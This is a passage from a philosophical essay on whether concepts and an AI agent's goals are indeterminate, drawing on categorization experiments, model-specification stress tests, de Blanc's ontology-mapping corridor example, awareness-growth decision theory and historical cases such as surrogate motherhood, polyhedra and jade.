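Undecided cases also arise when people apply common words to ordinary things. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students to judge 540 pairs, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and to repeat the judgments in a later session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The students agreed with one another about typical items, such as a chair as furniture, and about unrelated ones, such as a cucumber as furniture. For items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, they changed their minds on 22% of the items in between, but on fewer than 3% of the best examples and clear non-members. Carelessness alone would not explain this difference, because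 it would have affected the easy items too.

Categories can look much tidier than people's judgements of what belongs in them. In 1979, the psychologist James Hampton found that items ranged from clear members to clear non-members with no obvious break. According to *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter of Noba's online textbook, people only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges.

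Perhaps people disagree because the experiment gives them no reason to classify anything. Someone might call a television furniture when designing a living room but not when planning where to put the electrical sockets. *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, 2006) tested this idea on 60 students at the University of Chicago. The students classified 24 items in each of eight categories, including fish, tools, furniture and sports. Most of the items were chosen to include many possible borderline cases. One group of 20 got no context, another got a practical purpose, such as setting up a department store's stock database, and the third got a technical purpose, such as applying tax regulations.

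The stated purpose made almost no difference. On average, 18.6% of answers went against the majority with no context, compared with 17.1% for the practical purpose and 18.0% for the technical one. The main exception was tools in a department store, where disagreement fell from 21% to 17%, apparently because people pictured the layout of a shop. Three to four weeks later, 89% to 91% of the answers in each group were unchanged. In a second experiment, 40 other students explained each scenario aloud and thought about their approach before they started. Disagreement was then higher for the technical purpose (21%) than for the practical one (17%). If an agent classified things as these students did, telling it what its goal is for might therefore not settle most of the undecided cases.

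A different method bears on whether the answers are unknown or undecided. In *The Rumsfeld Effect* (2012), Hampton, Aina and colleagues gave 32 students 150 statements about general knowledge, categories and the students' own lives. Half the students had to answer true or false, while the others could also say that they were not completely sure. All answered again a week later. For general knowledge, the extra option raised the consistency of definite answers from 82% to 90%. For categories it had no such effect, with consistency at 82% with two options and 81% with three. In a larger experiment with 62 students and 132 category items, the corresponding figures were 83.2% and 83.6%.

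Statements about the students' own lives behaved like the category statements, with 88% for two options and 86% for three, although most of the autobiographical ones presumably had definite answers. So the results don't show that an olive's status as a fruit differs in kind from a fact people recognise they don't know. Hampton and colleagues explain the pattern by how people reach an answer. Someone who finds nothing relevant in memory can easily repeat "unsure", but when people find plenty and have to weigh it, both the result and their sense of being certain vary from week to week. The experiment therefore doesn't detect indeterminacy, but it does suggest that designers could not get a reliable list of a concept's borderline cases by asking people to mark the ones they feel unsure about.

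### What disagreement fails to prove

People can disagree about a determinate question because they lack information, as when two people argue about whether a distant animal is a dog, or because they use the same word for different concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for such conceptual differences among 1,799 people recruited online. Half of the participants answered questions about animals and half about American politicians. Each participant got one target, such as "finch", and saw 36 pairs of other items from the same group. For each pair, they chose which item was more similar to the target, for example a whale or a penguin. They saw every pair twice.

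Participants gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two people chosen at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. A statistical model grouped people who gave similar answers, allowing for their inconsistency, and the results implied at least ten to thirty variants of common concepts in the population. Yet participants tended to expect about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did.

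Each of these variants could be precise. If one person's "paperclip" includes every object of the right shape and another's includes only objects that can hold paper, they will disagree about a clip too small to hold paper, even though neither concept leaves the case undecided. Similarity ratings are also limited evidence about categories. Two people might disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree about which birds are finches.

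In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate disagreement over borderline cases from differences between people's concepts. In their first experiment, 253 people adjusted cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, and another 684 people rated the emotions in the resulting faces. These raters disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces were positive or negative, with an average distance between ratings of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for happy faces and 0.71 for sad ones. But when they rated how happy a face was, they varied more over the happy faces than over the ambiguous ones, so much of the disagreement was about clear cases.

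Differences between people cannot easily explain why the same student calls an olive a fruit one month and not the next. Yet even this change could come from the way people make judgements rather than from the concept itself. *What some concepts might not be* reports experiments on categories that seem to have exact definitions, such as "odd number". Participants still gave graded responses to members of these categories, even though no number is only partly odd.

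Two people could agree on a tiny clip's size, shape, material and history, and on everything anyone has said about paperclips, and still find nothing that decides whether it is a paperclip. If they gave different answers, neither could point to a mistake by the other. This argument for indeterminacy does not depend on how many people give each answer. Some philosophers hold that every concept has a hidden boundary. Unless they are right, the experiments make it plausible that everyday concepts have many such cases, but the experiments cannot identify them one by one.

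### A mouse and its cheese

Similar questions come up when researchers try to identify an artificial agent's goal. In a standard toy example, a simulated mouse moves around a grid containing a piece of cheese. On one definition, the mouse has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its movements. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese therefore scores higher than one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures cannot objectively establish which goal an agent has.

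They ask whether the mouse wants this particular piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. It might want the whole cheese or only some ingredient. It might also accept cream cheese or, absurdly, legal ownership of the cheese. More generally, one can describe a goal by a set of propositions S = {p₁, …, pₙ} and add another to get S′ = {p₁, …, pₙ₊₁}. If S includes the proposition that the mouse reaches some cheese, S′ might also include the proposition that the cheese is yellow. In a grid where all the cheese is yellow, both goals predict the same behaviour.

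These questions do not depend on any ontological shift, because the grid and its contents stay the same throughout. Some of them, however, are only unanswered, and an experiment could settle them. For example, a researcher can swap the cheese to see whether the mouse would chase a replacement piece. A simulated mouse's program determines what the mouse will do in any grid the program can process, but it may not determine whether a given action fulfils the goal or is a mistake. If a mouse trained on yellow cheese runs to a yellow bar of soap, it might have wanted yellow things all along, or it might have wanted cheese and made an error.

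Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that an agent's goal may depend on things outside the agent. A mouse that is only aware of searching for something yellow might still be searching for cheese, because of the role cheese plays in its surroundings. An engineer who found no representation of cheese inside the mouse could not therefore conclude that its goal was indeterminate. The surroundings might supply the missing content, leaving the goal with fewer gaps than the mouse's internal workings suggest. This thought experiment illustrates how goals might be unsettled but doesn't show how often they are.

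### Written rules for language models

There is more evidence on the written rules for language models. A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer's models should behave, and developers use these documents in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for situations that these documents fail to settle. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for a statement, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve a company's IT costs.

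Twelve models from four developers then answered more than 300,000 of these requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each of the two values. The disagreement on a request was the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value, across the twelve models' scores. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models, one of them also among the five, decided by majority whether each answer complied. All five answers failed or were doubtful for 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and for 5.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the specification. For example, it requires a model to assume that users have good intentions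 and also to avoid giving dangerous help, and a request can make it impossible to do both. Such rules have too much content, like Fine's nice₂, whose two definitions conflict for the number 15.

Other problems look more like undecided cases. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers. Overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one example, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one that contained no false statements. Two judges read the same rules and the same answer. One found that the answer complied with the specification, while the other held that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. In another example, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested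 other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer, and the specification did not state which kind of answer was better.

The requests were designed to cause trouble, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary requests fall into a gap. The judges could also have made mistakes, although Zhang and colleagues checked and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations. A specification is not the same as a model's goal, because training on an unclear document could still give a model definite dispositions, just as a court can develop a settled way of applying an unclear law.

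Later work has found similar disagreement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a method that measures a rule's ambiguity by the entropy of the verdicts from a panel of models. If a fraction *p* of the verdicts are that an action complies and the rest are that it doesn't, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 0 when the verdicts are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. The paper also reports another study in which different models applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. As with human judgements, high entropy could reflect a gap in the rule or differences between the judges.

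Small gaps can add up when an agent has to follow many rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) uses a principle from Kleene's three-valued logic. An action that breaks any rule breaks the whole set, but if a judge finds no violation and is unsure about at least one rule, it should be unsure about the set. If each of 20 rules independently leaves 2% of otherwise acceptable actions undecided, the whole set leaves about a third of them undecided (1 − 0.98²⁰).

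More detailed instructions do not always help. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a panel of language models judged which rules an automated checker could verify, first without and then with a decision procedure, rules for boundary cases and worked examples. On 73 rules for AI agents, the models disagreed about 33% of the rules both times, though about half of the disputed rules were different the second time. On regulatory texts, the extra detail reduced disagreement but moved the models away from the correct answer.

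## How can created indeterminacy be told from exposed indeterminacy?

Goal concepts can have undecided cases even if the ontology never changes, but an ontological shift might add more. Indeterminacy is *exposed* if it was already in the old ontology but went unnoticed until the shift, and *created* if the shift introduced it. One way to tell them apart is to compare the old and new ontologies state by state.

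### A test for new states

Suppose the old goal is a function g that assigns values to states in the old ontology, O₀. Unlike de Blanc's utility function, g may be partial, meaning that it assigns no value to some states. For an agent that knows only what office workers know, g might assign a value to a desk covered with ordinary paperclips but none to a desk covered with clips too small to hold paper. A map φ links each state in the new ontology, O₁, to its corresponding old state. The map runs from new to old because the agent now thinks in terms of new states and needs values for them. The agent values a new state y by finding the old state φ(y) and using that state's value, g(φ(y)). The goal carries over if both steps work.

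The second step fails if φ(y) is an old state that never had a value. For example, an agent that learns about atoms can describe a tiny clip as an arrangement of iron atoms. This arrangement corresponds to the same tiny clip, which g never gave a value, so the indeterminacy is exposed.

A different problem arises when two descriptions, D and E, fitted exactly the same old states, so nobody had to say which of them expressed the goal. If a new state fits D but not E, there are two candidate maps, φ_D and φ_E, and they may give the state different values. This has happened in past changes to scientific concepts. Such cases are hard to classify as created or exposed indeterminacy, because every old state had a value, yet nothing in g favoured D over E.

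The first step fails if a new state has no old counterpart. In quantum physics, a wire could in principle be in a superposition of bent and straight, and an office worker's ontology has no corresponding state. This looks like the clearest case of created indeterminacy, since there was no old state on which g could have been undefined.

A shift can also ruin a goal without making it indeterminate. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, uses the term "warrantless goals" for goals that turn out to have no basis, such as finding a sister who does not exist. Tegmark's AI, which wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven, may be in this position. If every new state corresponds to an old state with no souls in heaven, g gives them all a value of zero. The goal is still definite, but nothing the AI does can advance it. It would be indeterminate only if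 "soul" had stood for two things that the AI can now tell apart, such as an immaterial substance and whatever makes a person conscious.

### De Blanc's corridor

The test requires the map φ to be given already. De Blanc proposes a way to build one from the two models alone and tries it on a small example.

His ontologies are finite-state models, each with a fixed number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At every time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The whole model can therefore be described by a matrix Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x and one matrix A of observation probabilities. The two models share the same possible actions and observations, so they can be lined up.

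De Blanc's φ is a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one. Each column gives a probability distribution over the old states, and the value of the new state is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that their states can be matched one to one in a way that preserves structure, φ should be such a match, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should be close to one. De Blanc expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

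To find such a map, De Blanc also introduces a second one from old states to new, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He wants each model to simulate the other. The new model's prediction for an action should be close to the result of translating the new state into old terms with φ, applying the old transition matrix, and translating back with φ⁻¹. In other words, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total. His program starts from random maps and improves them step by step, a method called hill-climbing.

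In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The program reached different solutions from different starting points. The best of ten runs gave the following φ, where each column shows how one new cell corresponds to the old ones.

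| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave old cell 4 the value 1 and the other cells 0. Under the map, new cell 5 gets 1 and the others get 0, so the agent should still stand at the right end, which matches de Blanc's intuition. The right end is easy to carry over because it looks different from everywhere else in both models, and the agent can recognise it without counting cells.

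De Blanc mentions another answer, which he thinks stretches plausibility a little. Since the corridor is longer than expected, perhaps the agent should stand one step short of the right end, in new cell 4. So even this goal had two descriptions that picked out the same cell in the old model, "the right end" and "the fourth cell from the left", although the first is far more natural.

### A goal in the middle of the corridor

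For a goal about one of the middle cells, neither description is clearly more natural. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the third cell. De Blanc does not consider this goal, so the figures here are newly calculated from his matrix. The old goal gives old cell 3 the value 1 and the other cells 0. The new values are therefore the third row of the matrix, which gives new cell 3 the value 0.496, new cell 4 the value 1, and the rest 0.

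Each of the old model's four cells had a value, so no state was undecided. After the shift, it is unclear whether the agent should stand in cell 3 or cell 4. By the test, this looks like created indeterminacy. But in the four-cell corridor, the third cell from the left was also the cell next to the right end. Those two descriptions now refer to different cells, and the old goal never settled which description defined the target, because the choice made no difference in any old state. On that reading, the shift exposed an indeterminacy that was already in the goal.

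| Way of valuing the cells | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Third from the left" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Next to the right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| De Blanc's map | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The map's values depend on how the cells behave, so 0.496 does not measure how undecided cell 3 is. The two descriptions disagree about cell 4 just as much as about cell 3, yet the map gives cell 4 the full value of 1. The middle cell of the new corridor is two steps from either end, so it resembles old cells 2 and 3 about equally, and the algorithm divides it almost evenly between them. New cell 4 resembles old cell 3 because both are one step from the right end. For the same reason, if the goal had been to stand in the second cell, new cell 2 would get the value 1. In effect, the algorithm locates a middle cell by its distance from the nearer end. This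 rule is sensible, but it comes from the algorithm and was never part of the goal.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. A translated goal can therefore have a definite value for every new state even if the original goal did not determine those values. The method also cannot reveal that a new state has no old counterpart, because each column of φ has to add up to 1. Suppose the agent found a trapdoor from the corridor to a cellar. If the agent's possible actions and observations stayed the same, the algorithm would treat the cellar as some mixture of the four old cells.

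### One model instead of two

At the end of his paper, de Blanc suggests that the agent might not need two models. Its designers could give it a single model that includes all the possibilities but assign utilities to only some of the states. The agent would then have to generalise from those utilities to the other states.

The corridor is easy to redescribe in this way. The single model has nine states, four for a short corridor and five for a long one, and the goal gives values only to the first four. When the agent finds the fifth cell, it only learns which corridor it is in and keeps the same ontology. The five states of the long corridor lacked values from the beginning, so the indeterminacy now counts as exposed under the test.

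Yet the designers' instruction and the corridor are the same in both versions. The only difference is that the nine-state agent could represent a long corridor before it found one. If the instruction didn't settle what that agent should do in a long corridor, it is hard to see how it could have settled this for the four-state agent, which couldn't represent one. A critic could answer that it didn't need to, because the four-state agent's goal was only ever about short corridors. The disagreement is about whether a goal's content covers all possible situations or only those the agent can represent.

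De Blanc also proposes a way to avoid the question in practice. Before turning the agent on, the programmer could list a family of ontologies and translate the utility function into each. No shift within the family would then leave the agent without a value, but the translation rule would have filled the gaps, as it did for the third cell.

### Awareness growth

Decision theorists face a similar question about beliefs. The standard theory assumes that people know all the possibilities from the start and learn only which ones to rule out or consider less likely. Real people also come to think of possibilities that had never occurred to them, which decision theorists call awareness growth.

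In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of awareness growth, expansion and refinement. In their example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only whether the rent will rise. Realising that the landlord might sell the rented flat is an expansion, because it adds a possibility incompatible with all the old ones. If the tenant then realises that interest rates might rise, that is a refinement, because each old possibility splits into more detailed ones. In terms of the test, every new state has an old counterpart after a refinement, but the states added by an expansion have none.

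Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, show how both kinds can arise from the same set of choices. They define a state by the consequence that every available act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third act gives 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits into two. Discovering a third consequence instead gives 3² = 9 states, five of which have no old counterpart.

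This theory assigns utilities to consequences. Discovering a new act adds no consequences, so no value is missing. When a new consequence is discovered, the new utility function agrees with the old one on all the old consequences, but the old function does not determine the new consequence's value. One of Karni and Vierø's examples is Columbus, who could weigh reaching India against sinking but could not have listed discovering a new continent among the possible outcomes.

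A defender of stable goals cannot use this theory as evidence that old values survive a shift, because one of its axioms is that people keep their ranking of old consequences, and of gambles on them, as their awareness grows. Steele and Stefánsson give an argument for a related principle. Someone who expects to reverse a preference just by becoming more aware should be willing to pay now to prevent a later choice based on the new preference, but it seems irrational to pay to act on less information. Their argument excludes cases in which the experience changes the person's basic values, and a critic could say that an ontological shift is one of those cases.

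Richard Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* applies similar principles to beliefs. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, explains Bradley's rules with an example about tomorrow's weather. In it, someone gives cold and cloudy weather a probability of 0.2, then realises that the weather might be humid. This is a refinement, so the total stays at 0.2, and the person divides it between humid and dry. If the person instead thinks of mist, which in this example is incompatible with cloud, rain, snow and sun, the old probabilities shrink to make room, but if cold rain was four times as likely as cold snow, it still is. Both rules preserve the ratios between old probabilities, a principle known as reverse Bayesianism.

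Mahtani's objection to this principle involves the same problem as the third cell. Suppose you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be either of them. As far as you know, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" amount to the same thing. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you started with "landlord or tenant", this is a refinement, because "tenant" now splits into Bob and someone else. If you started with "landlord or Bob", it is an expansion. So whether the new possibility has an old counterpart depends on how you describe the old ones.

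A second example suggests that the structure of the possibilities does not show which description to keep. You are about to see the toss of a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always has a picture of a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and the lion a probability of one half each. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The old and new possibilities have the same structure as in the flat example. There, it is natural to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and lower both to make room for the other tenant. With the coin, however, heads should stay at one half, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the other half. The difference is that you know the coin is fair, which is a fact about heads and tails, whatever the picture.

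Background knowledge can settle the meaning of a goal in the same way. If an agent wanted to stand in the third cell only because it could reach a switch at the right end from there, it should now stand in cell 4. But this works only for subgoals, because a final goal has no further purpose that could decide between two descriptions.

The agent's dispositions might still decide between them. Mahtani thinks a model of awareness growth should include people's dispositions towards possibilities they are not yet aware of. Perhaps the agent was already disposed to choose cell 4 if it ever found a fifth cell. If such a disposition helps fix a goal's content, which philosophers dispute, the case was settled before the shift and there was no indeterminacy to create or expose.

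### Which situations does a goal cover?

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, De Canson (2024) argues that all awareness growth is refinement. Suppose someone has received a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, but has never heard of short stories. De Canson argues that this person already has a third possibility in mind, "something else", and that learning about short stories splits it into short stories and whatever remains, rather than adding a new possibility. Standard probability theory requires this third possibility, because anyone who considers a proposition must also consider its negation. Others object that nobody could sensibly assign a probability to something so unspecific. De Canson replies that people sometimes can. For example, if the giver loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the most likely answer.

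If de Canson is right, every new state has an old counterpart, even if it is only "something else". Most goals assign no value to "something else", so if a new state seemed to have no counterpart, its indeterminacy would usually be exposed. An agent might assign that value in advance, as in a later model by Karni and Vierø (2014), in which people give a utility to consequences they cannot yet imagine. But one number for everything unforeseen would not rank the unforeseen things against each other. If the person with the book had valued "something else" at 0.2 and then learned about short stories and plays, that number would not determine which of them is worth more.

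Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp the idea of all the other ways the world might be. They see no need to include possibilities that only a wiser observer could list, because they want to describe how an agent with limited awareness reasons. They accept that models with another purpose may need to include them. Bradley's model has both a background set of all possibilities, or all those the modeller can conceive of, and a smaller set of those the agent is aware of. In such a model of the corridor, it can be true both that new cell 3 had no clear value in the background set even before the shift and that every cell in the agent's own set had one.

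De Canson's argument is weakest where an agent is sure that its ontology is complete. De Canson admits that someone might be convinced that novels and poems are the only possible kinds of book, and so never consider "something else". De Canson treats this as an instance of the old difficulty that probability theory requires people to recognise every necessary truth. But an agent whose ontology allows only classical atoms may be very like this person. Quantum states would then not have even a vague counterpart in the agent's own set of possibilities.

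There is a better reason to think that a goal covers situations the agent cannot represent. Suppose the agent still believes there are four cells, starts at the left end and moves right twice. It concludes that it is in the third cell and has achieved its goal. An observer who knows about the fifth cell could already ask whether the agent is right. As with the borderline bald man in Fine's example, a later discovery does not change the earlier facts. So if nothing decides between the two descriptions after the discovery, it seems that nothing did before.

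The agent's goal was to be at some place in the corridor, and state 3 is part of a model. For the goal to be about the corridor, state 3 has to correspond to an actual place. If it was indeterminate whether that place was cell 3 or cell 4, the goal was indeterminate before the shift. A critic could reply that the agent had succeeded by the only standard it had, because it was in state 3 according to its model. But that standard would make the goal about the model rather than the corridor. De Blanc rejects goals that concern only an agent's observations for a similar reason, since the agent's builders care about its effect on the environment.

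The critic might instead say that "third cell" expresses a new concept after the shift, so nothing the old concept settled carries over. Mahtani considers the same defence of reverse Bayesianism. If "Bob" and "tenant" expressed new propositions once the other tenant came to mind, the counterexample would disappear. But if every growth in awareness produced new propositions, reverse Bayesianism would have no content. Similarly, if every shift replaced all the agent's goal concepts, the dissolution thesis would be true by definition. Even the goal of standing at the right end would dissolve, although the agent can pursue it exactly as before.

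If content covers all possible situations, the indeterminacy in the third-cell goal is exposed, and so is any gap that comes from a new state with no old counterpart. Created indeterminacy then requires a situation that the old goal settled and the new one does not. This could happen if an agent translated its goal and then discarded the original.

De Blanc's figures show how information can get lost in this way. He combines the two maps to take a state from the old model to the new one and back, and finds that it nearly returns to where it started. For the goal of standing at the right end, the values come back almost unchanged. For the third-cell goal, his figures imply that old cell 3 comes back with a value of 0.856 instead of 1, and old cell 2 with 0.134 instead of 0. An agent that had kept only the translated values and found itself in a real four-cell corridor would still prefer the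 third cell, but it would also see some value in the second, to which its original goal gave no value. With a rougher translation, it might have no clear preference between them. An agent that had also kept its original goal could consult that instead.

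## What do past changes in concepts show?

People have often had to decide how a familiar word applies to something new. In each case, one can ask whether a different decision would have fit the word's earlier use equally well. If two incompatible decisions would have fit equally well, the earlier use left the matter open, and the concept was already indeterminate before the new case arose. If only one would have fit, people were working out what their concept already implied.

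### Two women and one baby

Until the late twentieth century, the woman whose egg became a child was also the woman who gave birth. She usually raised the child too, though adoption and remarriage had long separated rearing from birth, and people spoke of adoptive mothers and stepmothers. Nobody needed a rule for cases where one woman provided the egg and another carried the pregnancy. Then doctors learned to fertilise one woman's egg and place the embryo in another woman's womb, so each woman had done something that used to make a woman a mother.

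Simon Blackburn's dictionary entry on open texture, which Shapiro quotes, uses this example and calls it "fruitless" to ask which woman is the "real" mother. People can avoid the question in conversation by using new terms such as "gestational mother", but legislatures and courts have to answer it because a child needs legal parents. Their answers have differed. English law treats the woman who gives birth as the mother, wherever the egg came from. In a 1993 dispute, California's Supreme Court instead chose the woman who had provided the egg and intended to raise the child. Both rules give the same answer for every ordinary birth, so both are consistent with the earlier use of the word.

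People identified mothers by childbirth long before they knew that women produce eggs, so earlier use supports calling the woman who gives birth the mother at least as well as it supports choosing the genetic mother. This counts against the objection that genes had already settled the matter, as they usually do for fathers. Biologists also knew about eggs and wombs well before anyone could move an embryo from one woman to another, so the gap required only a new medical technique, not a change of ontology.

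### Is a picture frame a polyhedron?

Mathematicians since antiquity have proved theorems about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. For most of that time they had no exact definition of a polyhedron. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler noticed that the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) always seemed to fit the formula V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

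The philosopher Imre Lakatos reconstructed the later debate about this formula as a classroom dialogue in his book *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). Shapiro retells it as a case of open texture. In the opening proof, the teacher imagines that the solid is hollow and made of rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. The teacher then draws lines to divide the remaining faces into triangles. Each line adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. Next, the teacher removes lines in ways that also leave the total unchanged, until only one triangle is left. For this triangle, V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes 2.

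The students then produce counterexamples, including a picture frame. Suppose its front and back are bevelled, so that each of its four sides has four flat faces. The frame has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The proof fails because the frame cannot be stretched flat after one face is cut out. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it also breaks the formula, with a total of 4.

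Some students call these objects monsters and deny that they are real polyhedra. Others restrict the formula to convex, "simple" polyhedra, although it also holds for some that are not convex. A third group accepts the frame as a polyhedron, gives up Euler's formula as a general truth and looks for a broader theorem, which mathematicians did find. If a solid has a single outer surface with *h* tunnels through it, and no face has a hole, then V − E + F = 2 − 2*h*. The frame has one tunnel, so V − E + F = 0. A fourth group decides that the notion of a polyhedron is too disorderly to be worth studying.

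All the students could count the frame's vertices, edges and faces, and no further measurement would have settled whether it was a polyhedron. Shapiro concludes that there was no determinate answer before the dispute. Mathematicians could have included or excluded the frame and still counted every cube and pyramid as a polyhedron, and they learned a great deal from both approaches. But they also had standards other than faithfulness to earlier use. The class quickly dismissed a proposal to define a polyhedron as any solid on which the teacher's proof works, because that would make the theorem true by definition.

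The word "face" also had a gap in its meaning. If the front and back of the frame are flat, one can count each as a single ring-shaped face. The frame then has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, so it obeys Euler's formula after all. A mathematician who wanted to settle what the formula covers would therefore have had to make at least two decisions.

Lakatos chose the students' arguments and compressed a long history into one classroom lesson. The dialogue is therefore better evidence that several decisions were possible than of how the mathematicians involved understood their own work.

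### Same size

"Same size" raises a different problem, because people had too many principles for it. One is Euclid's principle that the part is smaller than the whole, and another is that two collections have the same size if and only if one can pair off their members with none left over. The two principles never conflict for finite collections. But the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, and one can still pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and every number *n* with 2*n*. The even numbers are therefore fewer than the whole numbers by the first principle and equally many by the second.

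Galileo and Leibniz accepted infinite collections but held that they have no sizes, or that nobody can compare their sizes. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle and gave up the part-whole principle for infinite collections, and mathematicians now do the same. Shapiro cites a 2009 paper in which Paolo Mancosu describes a consistent theory that keeps the part-whole principle and gives up the pairing principle for infinite collections. This theory is less elegant than Cantor's and needs some rather arbitrary choices, but it gives the right answer for every finite collection.

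Shapiro distinguishes this case from open texture because earlier use gave conflicting answers instead of none, as with Fine's word nice₂. But the classification depends on how seriously people meant each principle. If they meant both to hold for all collections, their concept was contradictory, but if they had only finite collections in mind, it left infinite ones undecided. Shapiro also mentions the possibility that the part-whole principle was never part of the concept, and that people mistakenly believed it because they had considered too few cases.

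The difference matters for an agent whose goal depends on such a concept, because its designers can fill a gap by adding a rule and keeping everything they had said before, but if the goal's principles conflict, they have to give one up. Cantor's theory and the alternative are both sharpenings in the sense that they fit every case people had settled, but neither keeps every principle people had accepted.

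### Jade and its two minerals

The word "jade" now covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which look similar but differ in chemistry. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought Chinese speakers had applied their word for jade to both from the start, so it had always referred to both. LaPorte disagrees in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). According to Metapsychology's review, LaPorte holds that Chinese speakers used the word only for nephrite for thousands of years before they met jadeite. They then had to decide whether the new stone was jade too. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports LaPorte's conclusion that experts "simply decided" to treat jade as two natural kinds together.

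LaPorte uses such cases to argue that "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague in the language of earlier speakers, and that scientists made it true by refining the meaning of its terms. They could have refined "fish" to cover all finned animals that live in the sea. Scientists did discover that whales breathe air and suckle their young, but LaPorte rejects the well-established view that they also *discovered* that whales are mammals and not fish. The Notre Dame review adds that such decisions follow no consistent policy. For example, the public has not had to change its use of "jade", although the word covers two different minerals. One would expect more consistency if experts were only discovering the answer in the structure of things.

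The history is more complicated than either philosopher's version. Hughes, in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, dates the arrival of large quantities of Burmese jadeite in China to the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. By then the Chinese had treasured jade for several thousand years, which supports LaPorte's chronology. Hughes also writes that the Chinese understood that the new stone was different, and named its bright green variety *feicui*, after the kingfisher. So they coined a new word as well as extending an old one.

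Two other details in Hughes's account count against LaPorte. Early Chinese jade was "nephrite or another translucent material used for carving", so the old word may never have been limited to one mineral. Hughes also reports that the Chinese traditionally defined jade by its "virtues", which included a fine texture, toughness, a smooth lustre and the ability to take a high polish. If any stone with these qualities was jade, then jadeite had always qualified, and speakers did not need to decide whether to count it as jade.

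The European word has a separate history, which fits Putnam's account better. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish found people in Mesoamerica who prized a green stone, and named it after the pains in the side that it was supposed to cure. The English word "jade" comes from that name. The Mesoamerican stone was jadeite, but Europeans also came to use the word for Chinese nephrite. The French chemist Alexis Damour analysed nephrite in 1846, and in 1863 he found that some intensely green stones from China were chemically different. He named these jadeite. Europeans had been using one word for both minerals without knowing it. They could have kept the word for jadeite because they had applied it to that stone first, or for nephrite because of its much longer history in China, but they went on using it for both.

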